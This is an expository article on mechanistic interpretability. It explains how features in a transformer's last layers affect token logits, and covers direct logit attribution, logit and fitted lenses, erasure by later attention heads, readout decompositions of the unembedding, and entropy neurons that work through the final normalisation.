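# Features that raise token logits in the last layers of language models, and whether they have a causal role

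## What can read the output of the last layer

A large language model is a neural network that computes how probable each possible next piece of a text is. Nearly all such models today are transformers, which pass the text through a stack of similar blocks (the "layers") and produce a score for every entry in their vocabulary only after the last block. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study what the internal parts of a network do, often find parts in the last blocks whose activity raises the score of one particular word. Most of a transformer's internal signals matter because a later block takes them as input, but no block comes after the last one. Can a signal from the last block still matter, and if so, does it help explain why the model produced the word?

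### From a prompt to a score

A tokenizer splits the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from the model's fixed vocabulary. The model looks up an initial vector for each token and then updates one running vector per position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call this running vector the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is just the sum of the token's initial vector and everything the layers so far have added. A layer reads from the stream by applying a linear projection to it, and writes by adding a vector to it.

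Each block contains an attention sublayer and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) sublayer. The attention sublayer moves information between positions. At each position, it computes a query vector, compares it with key vectors from that position and all earlier ones, and uses the resulting weights to add up value vectors from the same positions. In the example, attention has to carry whatever the model has computed about the Eiffel Tower to the position of "of", because the model scores the next token there. The MLP sublayer works on each position separately. Each of its neurons computes one number from the stream, multiplies a fixed output vector by that number, and adds the result to the stream.

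Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the two steps of block $l$ at position $i$ as

$$x_i^{\text{mid},l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}^l(x_{\le i}^{l-1}), \qquad x_i^{l} = x_i^{\text{mid},l} + \text{MLP}^l(x_i^{\text{mid},l})$$

where $x_i^{l-1}$ is the state that enters the block. (Each sublayer also normalises its input first, which the notation leaves out.)

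A feature is a direction in these vectors together with an activation strength. The direction can be the output vector of a single neuron, or it can come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that researchers train to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A feature with direction $d$ and activation $a$ stands for a term $a\,d$ in the sum that makes up the stream.

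After the last block, number $L$, two steps remain before the scores. The final normalisation rescales the stream. In its older form, LayerNorm, it subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. The RMSNorm of models such as Llama 2 skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Then the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $w_v$ for each token $v$ in the vocabulary, turns the result into scores, the logits:

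$$\text{logit}_v = w_v \cdot \text{Norm}(x_n^{L})$$

Here $n$ is the last position of the prompt. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, from which the next token is chosen. For the Eiffel prompt, a decent model should give a high logit to " Paris" with a leading space, which most vocabularies list separately from "Paris".

This outline still largely applies to newer models. *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, last updated in April 2026, describes GPT-2 from 2019 and much later models such as DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 as structurally similar.

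### The unembedding as reader

The unembedding reads the output of the last layer, so a feature there can affect the logits even though no later block takes it as input. Suppose that a neuron in the last MLP is active at "of", and that its output vector points roughly the same way as $w_v$ for " Paris". That vector is one of the terms in the final state, and the unembedding takes the dot product of the final state with every row of $W_U$, so the logit of " Paris" goes up.

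Elhage and colleagues consider the limiting case of a transformer with no blocks, which looks up the vector for the current token and passes it directly to the unembedding. Nothing else in the network reads that vector. At best, the model can approximate how often each token follows the current one. The same path exists in larger models, where Elhage and colleagues say it seems to help with patterns such as "Obama" often following "Barack".

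*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) makes the stronger point that every change in the logits "eventually occurs due to a direct effect". For example, an early feature at the position of "Tower" can't directly change the scores for the next token, because the unembedding computes those scores from the stream at "of" alone. The feature has to change what some attention head writes at "of", which may then change what a later MLP writes. However many steps this takes, the last is always some component adding a different vector to the stream at "of" and the unembedding reading the sum. The paper adds that the effects sum only "up to a normalisation constant". A write can also alter the logits by changing the scale by which the final normalisation divides the whole stream, so *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) draws two causal paths from a neuron to the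 output, one of them through that scale.

McGrath and colleagues replaced the outputs of individual layers in a 7-billion-parameter model of the Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. Replacing an early layer's output had a large total effect on the logit of the top token, even though early layers had almost no direct effect on it. For very late layers, the only sizable effect was the direct one.

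A feature is not defective just because only the unembedding reads it, since some component has to write last. But this also makes finding such a feature less valuable, because any computation that ends in " Paris" must finish with a write that raises the logit of " Paris" relative to those of competing tokens, wherever in the network most of the computation happened.

The last write is linked even more closely to the token in models that share one matrix between input and output, such as Cohere's 2025 model Command A (*Command A*, 2025). In these models, raising the logit of " Paris" means writing along the input vector for " Paris", up to the normalisation. Most of the argument doesn't depend on this, and Elhage and colleagues warn against assuming in general that the unembedding undoes the embedding.

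### Which "last layer"?

Whether only the unembedding reads a last-layer feature depends on what "the last layer" means. The term can refer to at least three things: the state that enters the last block, the output of the last attention sublayer, or the output of the last MLP. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) uses separate symbols for the residual stream after a layer's attention and after its MLP, a convention worth adopting.

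The equations above describe a sequential block, in which the MLP takes $x^{\text{mid}}$, the state after attention has added its output. The last MLP in a sequential model therefore reads whatever the last attention sublayer writes at the same position. An attention head in the last block that writes a "Paris" direction at "of" may raise the "Paris" logit directly, and may also activate MLP neurons that raise it further or lower it.

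Some models instead use a parallel block, where attention and the MLP both start from the state that enters the block and the model adds their outputs together. The last MLP in these models therefore cannot read the output of the last attention sublayer. *Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) shows the two designs side by side. The parallel design is used for speed. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) reports that it saves a round of communication between processors, and that in an earlier codebase it had raised throughput by 15% with comparable loss curves early in training. Besides Command A, models that still use it include Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model that Cohere released in February 2026 and that *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) highlights for its parallel block.

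| Where the feature is | What reads it in a sequential block | What reads it in a parallel block |
|---|---|---|
| State entering the last block | Last attention (from this and later positions), last MLP, final normalisation and unembedding | The same |
| Output of the last attention sublayer | Last MLP at the same position, final normalisation and unembedding | Final normalisation and unembedding only |
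| Output of the last MLP | Final normalisation and unembedding only | The same |

The strict claim thus holds for the bottom row in both designs. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) refers to this case when it describes a final-layer neuron as one that "can only affect the final logit distribution". Neurons within the last MLP can't read one another either, since they all compute their activations from the same input and their outputs are combined only when they are summed.

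The case in the top row is easy to get wrong. A sparse autoencoder trained on the state that enters the last block has features that look like last-layer features and may align closely with rows of the unembedding, but the whole last block still reads them. Published equations don't always settle which case applies. *The Hydra Effect* gives equations in which the MLP reads the state that enters the block, which is the parallel form, but its text says that MLP layers follow attention layers in the model. From the equations alone, one would conclude that only the unembedding reads the last attention output in that model.

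Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GHC*, call ordinary residual connections the backbone of modern language models, but they note that several recent models have adopted a form of hyper-connections, which keep several streams per position instead of a single running sum. Each sublayer reads one weighted mixture of the streams and writes scaled copies of its output to all of them. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 43-layer model with 284 billion parameters, has four streams and learned mixing between them. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that the streams mostly stay separate in its layers 22 to 42. When they switched off the mixing there, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts text) rose by only 1.9%. No block follows the last one in this design either, so the argument still holds. But a feature's effect on the logits now also depends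 on how strongly the last sublayer writes to each stream and on how the model merges the streams afterwards, and a dot product with $W_U$ leaves both out.

### Why later positions cannot see it

Transformers use attention to read information from earlier positions, but no attention layer comes after the last layer to read its output. A last-layer feature at "of" is therefore not directly available when the model computes the word after " Paris".

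Later positions cannot read the last block's output at "of", $x_{\text{of}}^{L}$. When the last block attends from a later position to "of", it uses a key and a value computed from $x_{\text{of}}^{L-1}$, the state that entered the block at "of". Another position could read $x_{\text{of}}^{L}$ only if there were a block $L+1$ with its own keys and values. In general, a position can read from earlier positions only what they had computed before the same block, so whatever the last block's attention or MLP writes stays at its own position. It can affect later positions only through the predicted token, which the model takes as new input once it is part of the text.

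*Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* (Fan, Lavril and colleagues, 2020) criticizes the standard transformer for generating each new token without using the most abstract representations it has already computed for earlier tokens. The paper's Feedback Transformer merges the states from all layers at each past position into one memory vector and lets every layer at later positions attend to it. In that model, layers throughout the network could read a last-layer feature at "of" at the next step. However, training has to process the text token by token, whereas a standard transformer processes all positions at once.

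In standard models, a feature in the last MLP therefore affects a prediction only through its activation at the position that makes the prediction. Suppose such a feature is strongly active at "Tower" but inactive at "of", where the model predicts " Paris". It can raise the logits for tokens that might follow "Tower", but the prompt already fixes the next token as "is", so those logits go unused. The feature contributes nothing to the prediction of " Paris", even if the texts that activate it are about Paris.

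### What "causal role" can mean

Only one component can read a feature in the last MLP, and only at one position. Whether this gives the feature a causal role depends on what "causal role" means, and people use the term in at least three ways.

The weakest claim is that the feature changes a logit, which is almost always true of an active last-MLP feature. Removing the feature changes the logit for " Paris" unless its direction is exactly perpendicular to the row for " Paris" and it also has no effect on the normalisation scale. Exact perpendicularity almost never happens by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. Nearly every active feature therefore changes nearly every logit a little, and the only interesting question at this level is by how much.

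A stronger claim is that the feature changes the output, meaning the probabilities or the generated text. This doesn't follow from the weaker one. If " Paris" leads its nearest competitor by five logits and the feature contributes one of the five, the model still ranks " Paris" first without the feature. If the feature raises every token's logit by the same amount, the softmax cancels the increase and the probabilities don't change. To support the stronger claim, someone has to remove or change the feature and observe the output.

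The strongest claim is that the feature explains why the model chose that token. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) traces a strand of interpretability research to the question "Why did my model make this particular decision?" Comparing the model's output before and after an intervention isn't enough to answer that question. Among other things, an answer has to explain why the model chose this token rather than another. Suppose a feature raises the logits of " Paris", " Rome" and " London" equally. It may be the largest single contribution to the logit of " Paris", and removing it might make the model continue with something other than a city. But it explains only why the next token is a city, not why it is Paris. Ferrando and colleagues describe attribution methods that identify what favours one token over a specific alternative.

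An explanation also has to cover what activated the feature. Sharkey and colleagues treat the causes of a component's activation and its downstream effects as separate things to explain. A last-layer feature's downstream effects are about as simple as any in the network, but its causes span the rest of the model. Suppose attention had already brought "Paris" to the position of "of" ten blocks earlier, and the last-layer feature is active because of that. Removing the feature could well change the output, even though earlier layers determined the choice between Paris and Rome. McGrath and colleagues describe a related difficulty with attention layers. When they knocked out one attention layer in their model, a later one partly compensated, and they ask which of the two is then responsible. They leave the question open and suggest consulting the philosophical literature on actual causation.

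## Measuring how much a feature adds to a logit

The weakest claim about a last-layer feature, that it changes a logit, is also the easiest to quantify. Direct logit attribution (DLA) splits a final logit into the amounts that the model's components added to it. It needs no extra training or second run of the model, because nearly every step between the last layer's output and the logits is addition or multiplication by fixed numbers.

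### From a sum of writes to a sum of scores

The final state $x$ at the position that makes the prediction is the token's initial vector $e$ plus every sublayer's output there:

$$x = e + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(\text{Attn}^l + \text{MLP}^l\right)$$

One can split an MLP's output further, either into the contributions of single neurons plus a constant bias, or into sparse-autoencoder features plus a remainder that the autoencoder does not reconstruct. In both cases, a feature appears in $x$ as a term $a\,d$.

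Besides dividing the state by its root mean square $s$, RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate $j$ by a learned number $g_j$, the gain. The logit of token $v$ is therefore

$$\text{logit}_v = \sum_j \frac{w_{v,j}\, g_j\, x_j}{s}$$

The gain is the same for every input, so it makes no difference whether it multiplies $x$ or the unembedding. Researchers usually move it into the unembedding by replacing each $w_{v,j}$ with $g_j w_{v,j}$, a step they call folding. (In a model that shares one matrix between input and output, the gain has to go into a copy, because the input side still needs the original.) If $w_v$ now stands for the folded row, the logit is just $w_v \cdot x / s$. The dot product with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so every term in $x$ has its own share of the logit, and the feature's share is

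$$\frac{a\,(w_v \cdot d)}{s}$$

LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates. Because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, one can subtract the mean of $d$ from $d$ and proceed as before, with the standard deviation as $s$. Subtracting each folded row's mean from that row instead gives the same dot products. A feature that adds the same amount to every coordinate therefore contributes nothing in a LayerNorm model, although it can change the logits in an RMSNorm model. LayerNorm usually has a learned bias as well, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the prompt is. That amount isn't part of any feature's contribution, but it must be included for the total to equal the logit.

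The scale $s$ is the only nonlinear part. It depends on all of $x$, including the feature, so removing the feature would change $s$ and therefore every other component's share. DLA takes $s$ from the real run and holds it fixed, so the shares add up to the logit, apart from rounding.

Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, derives the same split for an attention head, without the normalisation. He writes the logits as $W_U(h + R(h))$, where $h$ is the head's output and $R(h)$ is what the model computes afterwards. The term $W_U h$ is the direct effect and $W_U R(h)$ is the indirect effect. For a neuron in the last MLP, nothing in $R$ depends on the neuron, so if the normalisation scale is held fixed, the neuron's contribution is its whole effect on the logits.

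### A worked example

Take a model whose residual stream has only three coordinates and whose RMSNorm has the gain $g = (1, 2, 1)$. At "of" in the Eiffel prompt, a feature in the last MLP has the direction $d = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and the activation $a = 5$, so it writes $(3, 4, 0)$. Everything else in the model has written $(4, 1, 1)$. The final state is $(7, 5, 1)$, and its scale is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{49 + 25 + 1}{3}} = 5$$

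Suppose the unembedding row for " Paris" is $(2, 1, 0)$. Folding the gain into it gives $(2, 2, 0)$. The feature then contributes $(2 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 4)/5 = 2.8$ to the logit of " Paris". The table repeats the calculation for two other tokens.

| Token | Folded row | From everything else | From the feature | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " Paris" | (2, 2, 0) | 2.0 | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| " Rome" | (2, 1, 1) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
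| " the" | (−1, 0, 3) | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.8 |

The feature supplies more than half of the logit of " Paris", but it gives " Rome" almost as much. What it does for " Paris" over " Rome" is the difference between the two contributions:

$$\frac{a\,(w_{\text{Paris}} - w_{\text{Rome}}) \cdot d}{s} = 2.8 - 2.0 = 0.8$$

The rest of this model contributes equally to the two cities' logits, so the feature accounts for the entire lead. Omitting the gain would give contributions of 2.0 and 1.6, which would halve the calculated lead.

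There is a more basic reason to prefer differences. Adding the same vector to every row of $W_U$ raises or lowers all logits together, and the softmax cancels such a shift. If we subtract $(2, 1, 0)$ from each folded row in the table, the model assigns exactly the same probabilities as before, but the feature now contributes 0.8 to " Paris", nothing to " Rome" and −2.6 to " the". So the figure of 2.8 depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero point. The gap of 0.8 between the cities doesn't, and neither does the gap of 3.4 between " Paris" and " the". When a token has no obvious rival, one can compare it with the average row of the vocabulary instead. (This average is over tokens. The mean that LayerNorm subtracts is over coordinates.)

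In some models, feature contributions don't sum exactly to the final logit. The Gemma 4 models, as He, Shen and colleagues describe in *Sparse Readout Prism* (2026), pass every logit $z$ through a softcap, $30\tanh(z/30)$, which keeps it between −30 and 30. This preserves the order of the tokens, but how much a feature adds to the capped logit depends on what the other components add. For example, a feature that contributes 5 before the cap raises the capped logit by about 4.95 if it moves the original logit from 0 to 5, but by only about 3.6 if it moves it from 15 to 20. The clean solution is to attribute the logit before the cap, where the sum is still exact, and to apply the cap only to totals.

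### Reading an unfinished state

DLA applies the unembedding to a single write. An older technique, the logit lens, applies it to the whole state partway through the network. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist (2020) took the states between the 48 blocks of the largest GPT-2 model, multiplied each by the model's own token matrix as if it were the final state, and looked at which tokens scored highest. The earliest states often gave nonsense. Later states gave shallow guesses, such as words of the right part of speech, and then approached the final prediction, often long before the last block. In one exception, a text repeated a phrase about the word "plasma", and the model predicted the second "plasma" only in its very last layers.

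Applying the unembedding to intermediate states doesn't necessarily give meaningful results. A network could perform the same computation as GPT-2 while rotating its state at every layer, which would make those results meaningless. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why this doesn't happen. Each block adds to its input instead of replacing it, which tends to keep the coordinates the same. Training with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also favours many small changes over a few big ones.

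How the lens relates to the real logits is clearest in the form used by Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. If $F^k$ is everything that block $k$ adds, then for any layer $l$

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,\text{Norm}\Big(x^{l} + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} F^{k}\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum over later blocks to zero. At the final state there are no later blocks, so the lens returns the model's logits. At any earlier state, it omits what the later blocks add and divides by the scale of the current state instead of the final one. Apart from that difference in scale, a logit lens reading is the direct logit attribution (DLA) of everything written to the residual stream so far.

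The omitted terms can be large. Belrose and colleagues compared the average probability that the lens gave each token in GPT-Neo-2.7B with the average that the model gave it. For most layers, the two distributions differed by 4 to 5 bits. By the same measure, the outputs of the 160-million-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Pythia models differed by 0.0068 bits. In more than half the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token.

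The logit lens can also mislead near the end of the model. He and colleagues ran it on Ministral-3-8B with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of". At "of", the top token was "city" from layer 19 to layer 24 and "Paris" from layer 25 to layer 31. At layer 32 it was a string of underscores, and at layers 33 and 34 it was "Paris" again. The state after layer 32 probably still carried the answer, along with something large that the last two blocks went on to change. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the states often shift sharply at the final layer. A feature of the state entering the last block can therefore matter to the output even if it looks meaningless when projected through $W_U$, and one that looks like a "Paris" feature can do something else.

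### Lenses fitted to data

The tuned lens is meant to correct for the blocks that the logit lens skips. For each layer, Belrose and colleagues trained a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ so that applying the logit lens to $A_l x^l + b_l$ matched the model's final distribution as closely as possible. The vector accounts for what later blocks add on average, and the matrix accounts for the change in coordinates. The tuned lens was much less biased than the plain lens, and it predicted text better in every model they tested, the largest of which had 20 billion parameters. Because it is trained to match the model's final prediction, it is best suited to estimating what a whole state will lead the model to predict, and it was not designed to measure what one feature adds.

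The Jacobian lens replaces this trained map with an average of derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, start from the Jacobian, the matrix that gives the change in a final state for a small change in an earlier one. They average it over a thousand prompts, over source positions $t$ and over all target positions $t'$ from $t$ onwards:

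$$J_l = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{l}_{t}}\right]$$

The lens then applies the usual normalisation and unembedding to $J_l x^l$. This shows what a state tends to make the model say, now or later, averaged over many contexts. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* announced the method on July 6, 2026. In one demonstration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to count to five while introspecting. The lens gave words such as "halfway" and "thoughts" until the last few layers, where it gave the next token instead.

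The Jacobian lens and the logit lens coincide at the final state. Changing the final state at one position doesn't affect the final states at other positions, so the averaged Jacobian is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the normalisation removes the multiple. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) examines how the Jacobian lens's approximation gets worse at earlier layers. It shows that the averaged Jacobian equals the best linear fit to the remaining computation if the states follow a Gaussian distribution. The two sources of error are that real states aren't Gaussian and that the remaining blocks aren't linear. In Qwen3-8B, both errors shrank as the layer being read approached the end.

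A fitted lens depends on the text used to fit it. He and colleagues fitted Jacobian lenses to English and to Chinese text and applied them to the same states from 80 prompts. On Ministral-3-8B, the two lenses gave different top tokens on 64% to 100% of prompts, depending on the layer. Two lenses fitted to different samples of the same language differed on only 1% to 10%. English and German lenses for Qwen3.5-9B also differed, on up to 87% of prompts at one layer. For a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the United Kingdom, the English lens gave "London" and the Chinese lens gave the Chinese word for London, from the same state. Gurnee and colleagues had treated English tokens read from a Chinese prompt as evidence that the model was computing in English. These results undermine that inference, because the fitting text alone can change which language appears.

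None of this affects DLA for a feature in the last MLP, because the only later component DLA has to account for is the unembedding, whose weights are taken directly from the model.

### Adding the effects of later blocks

A feature further back needs something closer to the Jacobian lens, but for a single direction. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, derive one for sparse-autoencoder features. Suppose the feature is part of the state after block $l$. Leaving out the normalisations, a small increase in its activation changes the logits at the rate

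$$\frac{\partial\,\text{logits}}{\partial a} = W_U\left[\prod_{k=l+1}^{L}\left(I + J^k_{\text{MLP}}\right)\left(I + J^k_{\text{Attn}}\right)\right] d$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and each $J$ is a matrix that maps a small change in a sublayer's input to the resulting change in its output. The $I$ terms represent the residual connections, which carry $d$ past each sublayer unchanged.

If one block is left, the product has one pair of factors. Multiplying them out gives

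$$d + J_{\text{Attn}}\,d + J_{\text{MLP}}\,d + J_{\text{MLP}}J_{\text{Attn}}\,d$$

The first term is the direct effect, which goes straight to the unembedding. The others are the last attention sublayer's response to the feature, the last MLP's response to the feature, and the last MLP's response to the change in attention. Each additional remaining block multiplies the number of such paths. The logit lens includes only the first term, $d$.

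For a feature after the last block, the product has no factors and equals the identity, so the expression reduces to $W_U d$. This is the DLA formula before multiplying by the activation and dividing by the scale. For a feature in the output of the last attention sublayer of a sequential model, the product still has one factor, $I + J^L_{\text{MLP}}$, and DLA leaves out the $J^L_{\text{MLP}}$ term.

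To test whether the extra terms help, Lee and colleagues forced features to chosen activations after 100 neutral openings such as "Findings show that" and recorded which 25 tokens rose most in the ranking. They then counted how many of these were in each method's top 25. Query Lens beat the logit lens in all four models, averaging 15.2% against 12.6% in GPT-2 Small and 10.6% against 6.1% in Gemma-3-270M. The advantage grew with distance from the output, as the formula would suggest. For one very early GPT-2 feature, the logit lens gave a jumble of word fragments, while Query Lens gave "forestry", "deforestation" and "WWF". But Query Lens still missed most of the promoted tokens. The derivative describes the effect of a small change at one operating point, and forcing a feature to a high activation is a large change.

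The tuned lens did slightly worse than the plain logit lens on this output test in all four models. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the tuned lens being trained on whole states, which combine many active features and differ in norm from a single feature direction.

Query Lens can also run backwards, from a feature to the input tokens that would activate it. The product of Jacobians then covers all blocks up to the feature's own, so it is longest for the last layer. In the tests, backward scores were lower for later layers, and forward scores were lower for earlier ones. Last-layer features are therefore the easiest to link to output tokens and the hardest to link to input tokens.

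### When later heads erase a write

Leaving out the indirect effect can be worse than imprecise, because later components may cancel what an earlier one wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case in GELU-4L, a transformer with four layers and a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They followed the output of one attention head in the first layer, L0H2, through the network. For this they used the projection ratio

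$$\text{PR}(r, b) = \frac{r \cdot b}{\lVert b \rVert^2}$$

which measures how much of the head's output $b$ is present in the residual stream $r$. It is 1 if the output is fully there and 0 if nothing of it is left.

The ratio stayed near 1 through the first two layers and fell to 0.12 after the attention sublayer of the third. Six of that sublayer's eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to L0H2's output, and together they typically removed about 91% of it. To test whether these heads were responding to L0H2 or would have written in that direction anyway, Janiak and colleagues subtracted L0H2's output from the input the heads used to compute their values. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on the heads reading L0H2's output. Models may erase signals this way because the stream has limited room, and clearing a used signal frees space for others.

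DLA calculates L0H2's contribution to the final logits as if its output were still present after the last layer. Janiak and colleagues looked for tokens whose unembedding rows pointed in the same direction as the head's output, and wrote prompts that made those tokens natural continuations. One prompt was a sentence about something in a cupboard, which the model could complete with " top" or " bottom". The logit for " bottom" was 1.07 higher than the logit for " top", and DLA attributed a significant part of that difference to L0H2. But in 300 random trials, replacing the head's input with unrelated text barely changed its contribution, because the head wrote much the same vector whatever the text was about. The same treatment greatly changed the contributions of four other heads that had also contributed highly.

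DLA's arithmetic is still correct here, since it assigns the erasing heads negative contributions that largely offset L0H2's positive one. Over a sample of ordinary text, the erasing heads' contributions were strongly anticorrelated with L0H2's (−0.70) and cancelled on average about 61% of L0H2's apparent contribution to the logit gap between the top two tokens. The mistake is to treat one term of the sum as the net effect of having that head in the model. This result comes from one head in one small model, and Janiak and colleagues say more work is needed to know how common it is.

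No later component can read the output of a feature in the last MLP and cancel it by adding its negative, because no block comes after that MLP. Other neurons in the same MLP may happen to write in the opposite direction, but deleting the feature wouldn't change what they write. The final normalisation can't selectively cancel one feature's direction either.

But a last-layer feature may itself erase what earlier components wrote. Suppose an early head adds 3 logits to " Rome" as a side effect of writing something that a middle layer uses, and a neuron in the last MLP subtracts those 3 logits again. DLA would accurately give the neuron a contribution of −3, which looks like strong suppression of " Rome", although the neuron only cancels the head's side effect. Detecting this requires looking at the contributions of earlier components to the same logit as well as the last layer's.

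### Splitting the unembedding instead

DLA splits the state into parts and leaves each token's row whole. He and colleagues do the opposite in *Sparse Readout Prism*. They train a sparse autoencoder on the rows of $W_U$, so that each row becomes a combination of shared directions:

$$w_v = \mu + \sum_i z_{v,i}\,u_i + r_v$$

The vector $\mu$ is the average row, $u_i$ is a direction that many tokens can share, $z_{v,i}$ is the amount of that direction in the row for token $v$, and $r_v$ is the part of the row that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. In the main experiments, each row can use at most 256 directions. Unlike the features in the rest of this account, these readout features are parts of the unembedding, and no neuron or attention head has to correspond to them.

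When one logit is subtracted from another, $\mu$ cancels, and each readout feature contributes $(z_{A,i} - z_{B,i})\,(u_i \cdot \tilde{x})$ to the difference, where $\tilde{x}$ is the normalised state. In Qwen3.5-2B, on a prompt about a programmer who has reproduced a crash and filed something, the logit for "bug" is 20.37 higher than the logit for "insect". The readout features contribute 20.43 and the remainder contributes −0.06, with the largest contributions coming from features about software defects. In Ministral's Eiffel example, separate groups of features for France, major cities and the spelling "par" raise the logit for "Paris".

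The reconstruction is good but far from perfect. Over 8,009 logit differences in six models, its median relative error was 10.1%, against 28.9% for the strongest simpler method, and it favoured the right token in 92.6% of cases. He and colleagues count a difference as covered if the reconstruction gets the sign right and its error is below half the true value. By that standard, coverage ranged from 71.6% to 81.2% across the models, 8.9 to 17.3 percentage points above the best alternative for each. Coverage was only 23% for the smallest differences and 97% for the largest, because an average error of about 0.7 logits can easily reverse the order of two nearly tied tokens. The explanations are also long. Depending on the model, it typically took between 65 and 107 readout features to account for 80% of the total absolute contribution.

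Their most useful example for last-layer features combines this method with DLA. The prompt mentions a source that nobody has checked yet, and Qwen3.5-2B has to name the right next step. Its logit for "verify" is 4.31 higher than its logit for "assume". Ordinary DLA attributes only +0.7 of that difference to the final layer, which makes the layer's role look minor. When the layer's contribution is split by readout feature, features for verification and checking add +3.5, so the others, including features for "assume" and related verbs, must sum to about −2.8. A search for important layers by net contribution would probably miss this one, even though its output contains strong components in both directions.

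Large contributions can also cancel within what a layer writes. If one neuron in the last MLP adds 3.5 logits to a difference and another removes 2.8, the layer's total is also +0.7, so a small total for a layer is no evidence that its individual features are weak. But each neuron is a part of the model that someone could switch off, while the dictionary's +3.5 belongs to a group of overlapping directions that were fitted to the model. When He and colleagues removed single directions from the final state of Qwen3.5-0.8B, the lead fell by about 1.7 times as much as the listed contributions implied, mostly because removing one direction also removed parts of others. Another dictionary could reconstruct the same lead and divide it differently, but the +0.7 would stay the same because it depends only on the model's weights and the fixed scale.

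## Effects that pass through the final normalisation

Direct logit attribution (DLA) holds the normalisation scale fixed, so it misses any feature that works by changing the scale. Such a feature can change every token's probability without contributing directly to any token's logit.

### A write that the unembedding ignores

Take a model with RMSNorm in which everything except one last-MLP feature adds up to a final state $x_0$ with a norm (length) of 10. The feature writes a vector $a\,d$ of norm 7.5, perpendicular both to $x_0$ and to every folded row of the unembedding. Its logit contribution is therefore zero for every token. But the norm of the state rises to

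$$\sqrt{10^2 + 7.5^2} = 12.5$$

The root mean square is the norm divided by the square root of the number of coordinates, so the scale $s$ also grows by a factor of 1.25. Every logit therefore shrinks to 0.8 of its value. If " Paris" led " Rome" by 5 logits, it now leads by 4. If these were the only two tokens, the probability of " Paris" would fall from 99.3% to 98.2%, and that of " Rome" would rise from 0.7% to 1.8%.

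Dividing all logits by the same positive number doesn't change their order, so in an RMSNorm model rescaling alone never changes which token ranks first. In a LayerNorm model it occasionally can, because the learned bias's contribution to each logit stays the same while the rest of the logit shrinks.

The scale can also go down. In general,

$$\lVert x_0 + a\,d \rVert^2 = \lVert x_0 \rVert^2 + 2a\,(x_0 \cdot d) + a^2 \lVert d \rVert^2$$

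If a feature writes against something already in the residual stream, the dot product of its write with the stream is negative. When twice the size of that dot product exceeds the squared length of the write, the state gets shorter, and the final normalisation widens every gap between logits.

Most features have both a direct and a norm-mediated effect. Let $z$ be a token's logit, $c$ the feature's contribution to it according to DLA, and $r$ the scale with the feature divided by the scale without it. Leaving aside any LayerNorm bias, the feature's presence changes the logit by

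$$c - (r-1)(z-c)$$

where the second term is the norm-mediated effect. In the three-coordinate model from the DLA example, the feature contributed 2.8 to the logit of " Paris". Without the feature the scale would be 2.45 instead of 5, and the logit of " Paris" would be 4.08 instead of 4.8. So removing the feature costs " Paris" only 0.72 logits, because everything else then counts for about twice as much. The lead over " Rome" still falls by the full 0.8 that DLA gave, since the other components had no preference between the cities. For " Paris" against " the", however, DLA gave 3.4 and the actual change is 1.1. (The feature makes up an unrealistically large part of this tiny model's state.)

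### Entropy neurons

Some neurons in real models come close to the extreme case. In 2023, Katz and Belinkov noticed that GPT-2 had neurons with large output vectors that barely interacted with the unembedding, and speculated that these neurons added a constant bias to the residual stream. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* found them again and called them entropy neurons, because raising their activations had an unusually large effect on the entropy of the output. Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is, so a confident prediction has low entropy.

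Stolfo, Wu and colleagues worked out the mechanism in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They looked for last-layer neurons with a large output vector $d$ and a low value of

$$\text{LogitVar}(d) = \text{Var}_v\!\left(\frac{w_v \cdot d}{\lVert w_v \rVert\,\lVert d \rVert}\right)$$

A neuron's logit variance is the variance, over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary, of the cosine between the neuron's output vector and the token's row of the unembedding matrix. A low value means that the neuron changes all logits by about the same amount, which has little effect after the softmax. If such a neuron has an output vector with a large norm, this suggests that it has some other effect, because weight decay should have shrunk the vector if it did nothing.

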